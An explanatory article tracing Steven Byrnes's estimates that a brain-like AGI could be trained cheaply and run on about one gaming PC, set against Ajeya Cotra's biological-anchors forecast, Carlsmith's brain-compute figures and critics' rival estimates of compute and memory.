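# Steven Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI needs only modest compute

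## 2020 and 2021: Cotra's biological anchors and Byrnes's first reply

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who argues that a machine using the human brain's learning principles could reach human-level intelligence on modest hardware. In the best-known version of the argument, a January 2023 post, he wrote that such a machine could probably run on one gaming PC. In that post, he used artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI that can do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and infers the way the brain does, without simulating the brain's neurons one by one. Large language models (LLMs), which engineers train mainly to predict text, are not brain-like in this sense.

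The argument depends on estimates of compute, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Writers on the subject use 1e15 to mean a 1 followed by fifteen zeros and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system needs to think at human speed. Training compute is the total FLOP needed to produce that system from a random starting state. A system can need little compute to run and a great deal to train, so the two need separate estimates.

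Byrnes's 2023 gaming-PC estimate concerns the compute needed to run an AGI. He had already discussed training compute in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), a reply to Ajeya Cotra's long forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The 2023 post does not discuss Cotra, so the contrast between the two authors is based on the 2021 post.

Cotra and Byrnes both took their figure for the brain from Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, which send each other electrical impulses called spikes across 1e14 to 1e15 connections called synapses. Working mainly from the number of spikes that cross synapses each second, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He put the chance that more than 1e21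 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He was estimating how much compute would be enough, and compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that a certain number is enough but not whether fewer would do. He also warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would rival the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, then estimated when that much compute would become affordable. Nobody could measure the requirement directly, so she took six guesses from biology, gave each a probability distribution, and weighted them.

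| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to adulthood | 1e27, later 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized computation with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
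| Neural network, long horizon | As above, feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

Cotra puts almost two-thirds of the weight on the neural network anchors, which use biology only to set the size of the model. She extrapolated the other quantities from existing networks, using the formula training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α. F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, meaning the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to set them, with K about 1,700 and α about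 0.8. For the medium horizon, her central values are 1e16 for F, 3e14 for P and about nine hours for H. These give about 6e14 data points of nine hours each, or around twenty billion human lifetimes of experience, and a total near 2e35 FLOP. Her median is somewhat lower because she used full distributions instead of only the central values.

Cotra's figure of twenty billion lifetimes, compared with the one a person needs, rested on how slowly stochastic gradient descent learns. This is the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of data. The StarCraft program AlphaStar, for example, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. Cotra thought it relatively unlikely that researchers could design by hand a learning algorithm that needed as little data as a person does. Natural selection had tuned animals' ability to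 learn over hundreds of millions of generations, and she thought engineers would probably have to recover that ability by brute-force training, in which a network slowly learns how to learn. Unlike an undiscovered algorithm, gradient descent already had a record of producing useful behaviour as networks grew.

To turn the compute requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve it every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, the resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

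### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Byrnes's thinking. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. At 2019 prices, that much computation cost about $10 million. AlphaStar, the largest training run of that year, used 1e23 FLOP.

Cotra then multiplied by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, to allow for human engineering being worse than nature's. One of her reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on the equivalent of a hundred lifetimes of text and was still nowhere near transformative. She also pointed out that a less efficient network would have to be larger, and a larger model needs both more compute per second and more seconds of training. Comparisons between human technology and nature also suggested a penalty, since manufactured objects tend to take three to five orders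 of magnitude more energy to make than their natural counterparts, and one to three orders more to run. Finally, babies may be born with abilities, such as a feel for faces, objects and language, that a machine would have to acquire or its designers would have to supply by trial and error.

The factor of 1,000 brings the median to 1e27 FLOP. Cotra still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. She reasoned that it would hold only if a model far smaller than the brain were enough, with feedback every few seconds, or if researchers beat every known trend in data efficiency within two to five years. She also objected that if 1e24 FLOP or a little more were enough, many rich companies could already have trained a transformative model, and none had. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the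 anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes began with assumptions that he did not defend and said he did not exactly believe. He assumed that human intelligence has a "secret sauce", a learning algorithm with an accompanying inference algorithm, and that it differs fundamentally from a deep neural network, not just in architecture. He also assumed that people could understand this algorithm, though nobody yet did, and that someone would eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI before any unrelated line of research did so. He noted that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected all this, and wondered whether "disagree" was the right word for his response.

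These assumptions answer several of Cotra's objections. The scaling laws that relate model size to data come from deep networks, and there is no reason to expect a different kind of algorithm to follow them. An algorithm that copies the brain's way of learning should need about as much data as a brain. Rich companies had trained nothing transformative, but they could not have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

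His answer on engineering inefficiency does not depend on the secret sauce. Byrnes argued that Carlsmith's figure is already a translation from neurons into computer arithmetic, so it already accounts for the inefficiency of computers. He used energy as an example. At 5e9 FLOP per joule (he later allowed that the true figure might be much lower), 1e15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, four orders of magnitude more than the brain's 20 watts or so. Someone who then raised the estimate to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human artefacts are generally a thousand times worse than natural ones, would be counting the same inefficiency twice.

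The double-counting argument seems right when applied to Cotra's comparisons with manufactured goods, which have since drawn a separate complaint. David Schneider-Joseph observed, in a comment highlighted by the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 422* (2026), that Cotra had placed human technology about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain on evidence such as comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of that evidence would have given much the same number twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning. But the double-counting argument does not answer Cotra's point about data. A network that needs a hundred lifetimes of reading performs more operations in total, even if the estimate of its compute per second is exactly right. To answer that point, Byrnes has to assume that the new algorithm learns like a person.

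He then argued that the factor should be far below 1, at least after a few years of optimisation. Simulating the brain's neurons on a chip gives a factor of exactly 1 by definition. Anyone who understood what the neurons were computing could program that computation directly, much as a laptop multiplies two numbers without simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator. His biological example was the central pattern generator, a small circuit of perhaps thirty neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round. A programmer can replace it with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ). Byrnes added that chips are also about seven orders of magnitude faster than neurons, which allows ways of computing that a slow, massively parallel brain cannot use.

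The sine wave is a favourable case because its neurons do something simple and well understood. No one knows how much of the cortex would compress like that. Carlsmith's bridge allows a factor below 1, and Carlsmith found the case for smaller budgets more compelling than the case that larger ones are necessary, but neither consideration supplies a number.

Byrnes concluded that training a transformative model from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and that optimised, industrial-scale systems for training one could plausibly follow within ten years of someone discovering the algorithm. By "plausibly" he meant a probability above 25%, and he declined to offer a full distribution. If he is right, there is already a large compute overhang, meaning that enough chips exist to put the algorithm into wide use as soon as someone finds it.

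Byrnes reached the figure of ten years by adding the time to develop and scale up the algorithms to the time to train the model. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in 2012, to the billion-parameter GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed three to six years for a successor to deep learning, because much of the money, hardware and expertise would carry over. Training might add fewer than five years. AlphaStar took 14 days for 1e23 FLOP, and at that rate 1e24 FLOP would take 140 days, or about 80 subjective seconds for every real second. He expected one or two full runs to be enough, after smaller experiments, since OpenAI appeared to have trained GPT-3 at full size only once.

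The argument's weak point is whether the work can be split across chips. One comparison of supercomputers with the brain, based on how fast each passes messages around a network, implied that the best machines of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time, so simulating thirty subjective years would take decades. Byrnes, who said he was no expert on parallel computing, replied that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each handled a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most messages would stay on one chip. By his rough count, the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the figure used in the comparison.

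### How much the assumptions carry

The assumptions mainly weaken Cotra's market argument and her scaling laws. This is fair, since the absence of a transformative model in 2020 reflects the methods companies were using, so it is little evidence about a method they didn't have. But removing an objection to cheap training doesn't show that training would be cheap, and the $10 million figure depends on premises outside the list.

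The most important uncertainty is in Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain's ordinary signalling and learning, which has a range of 1e13 to 1e17. At 1e17, a lifetime of computation comes to 1e26 FLOP, which would cost $1 billion at 2019 prices. A factor well below 1 could bring that back down, but that factor is also a guess. Another gap is that even a learning algorithm identical to the brain's would need something like a newborn's initial wiring and drives, and finding these could take many failed runs. Byrnes left some of Cotra's reasons unanswered, including innate priors, because answering them would have required a long discussion of neuroscience. The ten-year figure rests on a single historical analogy and the chip-traffic estimate.

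Byrnes's 25% is also conditional on his assumptions. A reader who gives those assumptions a one-in-four chance and accepts the 25% ends up at about 6%. This is close to Cotra's 5%, but the two numbers measure different things. Hers is the chance that the lifetime anchor describes the algorithms of 2020, while his scenario begins with an algorithm that nobody had in 2020. Cotra thought it unlikely that people could find and write down a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, whereas Byrnes assumes in his post that they can, and this is where they differ.

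### The anchors in hindsight

Cotra's framework has held up rather well, though her dates have not. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and coming close on both spending and the price of computation. Her large error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when the later estimate is 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, adjusted its result downwards, and said that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, puts the growth in effective compute (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of its use) at 10.7 times a year, against an expected 3.6. Over five years, that difference compounds to a gap of more than two hundredfold. When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, its date for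 AGI moved to 2030.

These errors do not specifically support Byrnes, although he too thought that Cotra's estimate of the required compute was too high. The efficiency gains came within deep learning and are not a sign that anyone has come closer to the brain's algorithm. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two changes stand out, namely the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, by the Transformer in 2017 and 2018, and a correction in 2022 to the balance between model size and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better data may account for most of the measured gain, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

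The lifetime sum has also done poorly as a description of deep networks. Google's language model PaLM had used about 2.5e24 FLOP by 2022, as Epoch AI noted, more than the 1e24 of a human lifetime, and it was not transformative. Cotra's multiplier and Byrnes's view that such networks are the wrong kind of algorithm both predict this result, so it does not help decide between them.

A new paradigm would have separated them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic of the report, had expected one to upset its calculations, but Alexander judged in February 2026 that none had arrived. He did not think the shift around 2024 towards models that use more computation while answering was large enough to qualify. The discovery Byrnes described was thus still hypothetical five years later, while LLMs had advanced much faster than Cotra expected. That casts doubt on the proviso Byrnes attached to his fourth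 assumption, that no other route reaches transformative AI first.

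## January 2023: how many operations per second the brain's work needs

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated the compute needed to run a finished AGI, not to train it. He assumed that people know how to build an AGI with von Neumann's ability in science, and that they have had three years since the method became widely known to make it efficient. He gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run it at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a single high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at 20% of human speed or better.

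Byrnes's figure of three years is based on the assumption that the AGIs themselves contribute little to the work. He would shorten the period if they helped and lengthen it if the method stayed secret. His claim is compatible with a first AGI that fills a data centre, and it implies nothing about when anyone will discover the method. He described all his numbers as Fermi estimates, meaning rough orders of magnitude, and said he could easily imagine changing his mind.

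Running at a fifth of the speed takes a fifth of the operations, and another decade of chip development should help further, yet together these raise the probability by only ten percentage points. Most of the remaining 15% must therefore cover cases where the estimate is wrong by a very large factor.

### The brain as an upper bound

A human brain does everything a human-level AGI has to do, so the amount of computation it performs is enough for human-level AGI. People who agree on this draw opposite conclusions.

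Some people expect AGI to become far more efficient than the brain, because evolution has no foresight and barely selected for writing code or inventing technology. Chess is their most encouraging example. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes found this plausible from a rough comparison of a chess network, with under 50 million parameters, and a honey bee, with perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would do science better than people. Yudkowsky went much further, saying he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though Byrnes knew of no written justification for that.

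Byrnes has limited sympathy with this view. When people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. Leaving out abilities that an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, might halve the compute required. He gives more weight to the change from neurons to chips. In his view, the whole cerebellum, which contains half the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

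Others share Cotra's doubt that programmers can match evolution's tuning by hand, and expect AGI to remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time. Byrnes mostly disagrees. He accepts that some tuning matters, such as in the network's architecture, but thinks a small team of programmers could do it by trial and error.

The gaming-PC claim depends much more on this second judgement. Although the brain shows that an algorithm that needs this little compute exists, people might not find one within three years of building their first AGI.

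### Counting spikes

To estimate the brain's own total, Byrnes started from Carlsmith's "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. The method ignores anything inside a cell that doesn't affect those signals. It multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each, then by the FLOP needed to compute the effect of one spike.

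| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e14 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 to 1e15 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e13 to 1e14 |

The RTX 4090 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes's lower figure is about an eighth of that, and his upper figure is slightly more.

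Byrnes's synapse count looks well supported. He traced the figure of 1e15 to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded up several quantities and treated every neuron as a cortical pyramidal cell. Pyramidal cells have thousands of synapses each, but many neurons are other kinds. For the firing rate, he preferred 0.1 because the fastest-firing neurons are small and contribute little to an average over synapses. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience who disputes much of the rest, agreed that 1e14 spikes through synapses per second is the better central estimate.

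The choice of one FLOP per spike is less secure. Carlsmith thought one FLOP would cover various simple models of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and he allowed another factor of 100 for complications. Byrnes pointed to a model of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. In the simplified version he gave in the comments on his post, synapses sit in clusters of ten. When all ten receive a spike at once, the branch fires a local spike, whatever the other clusters are doing. A program can represent this with an AND inside each cluster and an OR between clusters, which takes far less than one FLOP per incoming spike. Byrnes called the model suggestive, but he strongly suspected that dendrites do other things too, and he doubted that real clusters are so neatly separated.

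The simplified model also has all the neurons firing in step with a clock, while others budget extra computation for the timing of spikes. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* records that in a 2010 book, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. Marblestone thought the number reflected the shape of each response over time, which determines whether incoming spikes coincide and add up properly. At 40 FLOP, Byrnes's own spike count gives 4e14 to 4e15 FLOP/s, or 5 to 48 cards.

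Byrnes's calculation also has no separate term for a neuron's "decision" about whether to fire. Carlsmith budgeted 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which adds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s across 1e11 neurons. He expected many computational neuroscientists to consider the top of that range unnecessarily detailed. But even 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the range's geometric midpoint, would require twelve cards.

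### From neurons to the algorithm

Byrnes's upper figure of 1e14 operations per second is slightly more than a card rated at 8.3e13 can perform. His safety margin is a further reduction, perhaps by a factor of 100, which he said he was stating without justification. The reduction comes from programming the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its neurons, a saving he had argued for in 2021. He did not include it in the 1e14 figure, which is one reason he called that figure a very conservative upper bound.

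Byrnes reused his pocket-calculator analogy, this time with rough numbers. Multiplying directly takes a few clock cycles, while simulating the calculator means tracking thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors. In December 2025 he added a second illustration, from a 2011 *Ars Technica* article about emulators, programs that let one computer run another's software. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, imperfect emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, with some patches for particular titles. Another program simulated old games transistor by transistor, and the fastest computer of 2011 could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

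Three gigahertz is 120 times 25 megahertz, which is close to the reduction Byrnes wants. The example shows well that unnecessary fidelity can require a huge amount of extra computation. However, even the imperfect emulators needed more computing power than the console, with a clock about eight times faster. Their programmers could also find out what the console's chips were supposed to do. Byrnes assumes equivalent knowledge about the brain by assuming that people know how to build the AGI. That may be too generous, because engineers can build a working system without knowing which parts of it are necessary.

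There is also a risk of counting the same saving twice. One FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly all of a neuron's chemistry and electrical detail, so it resembles the imperfect emulator more than the faithful one. A further 100-fold saving would have to come from a higher level of organisation. Byrnes suggested the minicolumn, a tightly connected group of about 100 neurons in the cortex. He said that nobody really knows, but his best guess was that a future programmer would write one function that does what a minicolumn does, without simulating each of its neurons.

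### Learning and sparse connections

Barak Pearlmutter, another researcher Carlsmith consulted, was comfortable using spikes through synapses to estimate the compute needed for "non-adaptive processing", according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*. That excludes learning, which is the basis for one of the larger rival estimates.

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, accepted the figure of 1e14 synapses but estimated 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's estimate of about one. He treated each small compartment of a neuron as a system of roughly ten interacting variables that changes about 100 times a second. The total is 1e17 FLOP/s, which would require 1,200 cards. Much of this activity is too slow to affect what a brain is thinking at a given moment, but Dalrymple argued that it still affects what the brain learns. He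 said his estimate would be much lower for inference alone.

The objection is relevant to running a finished AGI because Byrnes regards learning on the job as essential to real AGI, so the running compute must include some of the computation for learning. In a 2024 note, he guessed that the brain's tracking of many unlikely hypotheses, which he considers important for learning, is relevant to fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses. If Dalrymple's full rate applied only 1% of the time, the average would be 10 FLOP per synapse per second and the total would be 1e15 FLOP per second, or twelve cards. Fitting that onto one card would again require part of the unexplained factor of 100.

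Cannell objected that a graphics card would have to do many operations that the brain skips. In the brain, a synapse does work only when a spike arrives, and most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them. A graphics card reaches its rated speed by multiplying dense matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and it processes every entry, including the zeros. Cannell estimated that a matrix holding the brain's 1e14 synapses would need at least 1e15 entries, and that the card would have to process them all about 100 times a second. That makes 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the number of spikes per second.

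Byrnes replied, most fully to a different commenter, that a programmer need not copy the brain's wiring. If the brain represents something by a sparse random set of active neurons, a program could give each set a serial number and look it up. This would remove the zeros, but it would also replace matrix multiplication, which the card does fastest, with lookups, whose speed depends heavily on memory.

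Byrnes had a stronger reply in GPT-3, which already runs on dense hardware. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, the computation for a single training step, takes about 3e11 FLOP. By comparison, a human thought lasting 0.3 seconds would take 3e12 FLOP, ten times as much, if the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s and language and high-level concepts occupy a tenth of it. Cannell put GPT-3 nearer 8e11 and the brain somewhere between 3e11 and 3e12, so he considered the two about equal. His explanation was that the brain's language areas act like a much larger network than GPT-3, trained on perhaps 100 times less data.

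Cannell's explanation supports most of Byrnes's case about the compute needed to run a brain-like AGI. It implies that a dense network can do the work of a piece of cortex with a similar number of operations, provided GPT-3's output is comparable. But such a network is small because it is trained on a huge amount of data, so the explanation would not help Byrnes argue that the same system also takes little compute to train.

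Cannell's own writing also suggests that 1e17 is what a particularly inefficient approach would need. In *Brain Efficiency* he judged that a single 2021 graphics card had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's low speed, but far too little memory. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency* he added that about 1,000 cards could run 1,000 copies of one such network if people understood what is still unknown about how the brain works.

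### Imitating single neurons

The highest estimates come from treating each neuron as a complicated device. Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity*, argued that the brain's connections process information themselves, which he thought adds several orders of magnitude to its complexity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They described a 2021 finding by Beniaguev and colleagues that imitating one cortical neuron takes an artificial network with several layers. Carlsmith had already noted that a 2020 version of this work could suggest about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 1e10 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, compared with 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron under Byrnes's upper figure.

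The calculator analogy applies most directly here. The size of the imitating network shows how much computation such a network needs to reproduce a neuron's behaviour, but the neuron's contribution to thinking may be much simpler. A commenter on *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* similarly objects that Dettmers leaves no room for computational shortcuts where evolution used brute force. The commenter also notes that the brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so some of its odd design may have little to do with intelligence.

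Carlsmith's figures for the retina vary widely with the method. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who counted only the detection of edges and motion, arrived at 1e9 calculations per second. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells are 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e12 to 1e15 by the first method and 1e16 to 1e20 by the second. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changing light, but Carlsmith found it plausible that the networks use much more computation than the job requires.

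Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses 1e10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise. Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computation it would take to match human performance. His guesses put the whole brain between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s. Byrnes's range is at the bottom of this one, which gives it some support, though Carlsmith described his inputs as "very made-up".

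The table converts the main estimates into RTX 4090s, on the generous assumption that every card runs at its full rated speed.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, before the factor of 100 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 1e15 | 12 |
| Dalrymple, including learning | 1e17 | 1,200 |
| Cannell, direct emulation on dense hardware | 1e17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, January 2023 | 3e17 | 3,600 |
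| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1e20 to 1e21 | 1.2 million to 12 million |

The Metaculus figure is the median of 108 forecasts on a public prediction site, for a human-parity AGI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought it too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. The site's test for AGI was much easier than his own von Neumann standard, and he suggested that forecasters might be imagining an enormous LLM passing it by brute force. In the site's comments, he found only one specific argument for such high numbers, from Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre expected evolution to have brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. By Carlsmith's calculation, an ideal computer at that limit could perform about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. Byrnes answered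 that the brain spends much of its energy on things other than computing. A long nerve fibre, for instance, uses energy to pump ions just to move a signal.

### How the estimate could fail

Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found the principle a few years later. He gives less weight to the possibility that they will use an overcomplicated algorithm in which only one small part is needed, because he expects someone to strip out the rest within three years.

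Recent progress in deep learning is a rough guide to how much efficiency could improve in three years. In his review of Cotra's forecast, Alexander used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by 200% a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 over three years. At that rate, an AGI that first needed 1,000 graphics cards would still need nearly 40. The estimate describes training within an established paradigm, and a new method might improve much faster at first. It would have to if it started that far from the brain's efficiency and were to close the gap in three years.

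## 2023 and 2024: how much memory it needs, and the corrections

A graphics card that performs enough operations per second can still run a brain-like AGI too slowly if it spends most of its time waiting for data. The card's memory is separate from its processors, so it has to move every number to a processor before using it. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. The brain avoids it because a synapse both stores learned information and does the calculation when a spike arrives.

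Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can fetch from memory. The RTX 4090 can perform 8.3e13 operations per second but fetch only 1e12 bytes per second, so it must use each byte about 80 times to keep its processors busy. A data centre can do this by serving many users at once, because it can use each fetched parameter for all of them. A single mind thinking one thought at a time can reuse each parameter much less.

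### The estimate of 10 GB

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that memory would probably not be the limit, because an adult brain holds far less learned information than its synapse count suggests. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that an LLM of 2022 also knew, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology. He also guessed that GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at 32 bits each, could shrink to 100 GB with little loss and still hold 100 times as much of this kind of knowledge as any person. A person would then hold about 1 GB of it, or roughly 1e10 bits. If the rest of the cortex is similar, the whole holds about 1e11 bits, which he rounded to 10 GB. That is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, given 1e14 synapses.

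The rest of the cortex handles functions such as vision, hearing and movement, where a comparison with GPT-3 doesn't help. Byrnes pointed out that decent models already existed for recognising speech, segmenting images and controlling robots, and he believed that all of them would compress to less than 1 GB. He asked what the hundreds of extra gigabytes in a larger estimate were supposed to contain.

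A commenter called hold_my_fish objected that the comparison with GPT-3 is nearly circular, since it depends on a 2022 LLM already having all the information that human-level language requires. The number most open to challenge is the factor of 100, which is a guess. If a person knew as much of this material as GPT-3 did, the same steps would give 1,000 GB for the whole cortex.

As a cross-check that doesn't depend on LLMs, Byrnes calculated that storing 100 bits per second for 25 years also comes to about 10 GB, and he thought that rate was, if anything, too high. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) later put human throughput at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a typist who produces 120 five-letter words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, in English, which is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Champions who memorise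 the order of a shuffled pack of cards take in about 18 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 GB in a hundred years, and the genome adds at most 0.8 GB.

These results make 10 GB look generous, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so pressing the same key slightly harder adds nothing. A person might retain a great deal that no task reveals. Zheng and Meister found no convincing mechanism for this. They gave the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains rewired in response. The kittens had learned that edges came in a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, which is worth about two bits. That is only one statistic of the visual world, and people also learn faces, voices and movements without trying. Still, even if the true rate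 were ten times higher, a century of learning would come to less than 40 GB.

If the AGI's entire long-term memory took up 10 GB, the card could read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes had no tight argument that this is enough for human-speed thought, but he considered it very likely. He also doubted that a brain uses all its knowledge for every thought. People often need a reminder before they notice that a painting resembles a drawing they once saw, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them.

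The card must also hold short-term information, such as the contents of working memory and how recently each neuron fired. Byrnes expected this to take less memory than what the brain has learned, because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron is 20 GB, twice his figure for everything the brain has learned. His estimate therefore relies on a program that doesn't track individual neurons. If the program kept one byte for each minicolumn of 100 neurons, the total would be 0.2 GB.

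### Why so many synapses might hold so little

Byrnes's clearest example is the visual cortex. An image-recognition network learns to detect edges once and applies the same parameters across the whole image. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each probably has to learn edge detection separately. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he had no equally clear explanation for most of the rest.

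His broader explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the comments he added that ten neighbouring synapses may act as one connection, and that several minicolumns may duplicate the same connection. Another commenter, AI_WAIFU, suggested that the brain has far more synapses than it strictly needs, and that the extra ones help it learn from less data and cope with noisy and dying neurons. A chip would not need spare synapses to protect against dying neurons, but it might well need them to learn from less data.

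Byrnes's 10 GB is an estimate of total information, however the brain encodes it, so it depends little on where memories are physically stored. Byrnes favours synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, doubts that synapses hold lifelong memories, since most of their proteins last months or less, and suggests that the cell nucleus may do so.

### Cannell's objection

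Cannell agreed that the brain's information content is probably far below 1e14 bytes, but he denied that one can infer from this how large an efficient circuit must be. In his view, compact storage always requires more computation. One of his examples was a neural network that encodes a three-dimensional scene. The network has to use all its parameters to reconstruct a single point, whereas a hash table of the same scene takes up much more memory but finds the point in a few steps. By this reasoning, an AGI compressed to 10 GB would spend its time recomputing things that a brain can look up.

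Byrnes accepts that such a trade exists. But he doubted that a computer built on the 286, a 1982 Intel chip that can address only 16 MB of memory, could hold enough knowledge for human-level thought, or that it was fast enough to make up the difference by recomputing.

In his comment on the post, Cannell assumed one byte of bandwidth for each of 1e14 synaptic operations per second, which comes to 1e14 bytes per second, or the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. He had earlier argued that about 1,000 cards were needed because of memory, which Byrnes reported as a claim about training. The larger number fits the storage problem better, because 100 cards with 24 GB each hold 2.4 TB, or about a fifth of a bit per synapse, while 1,000 cards hold 24 TB, or about two bits per synapse.

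Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage existed to save computation, the brain should do far more thinking per operation than GPT-3 does. In his comparison, however, GPT-3 used only a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas.

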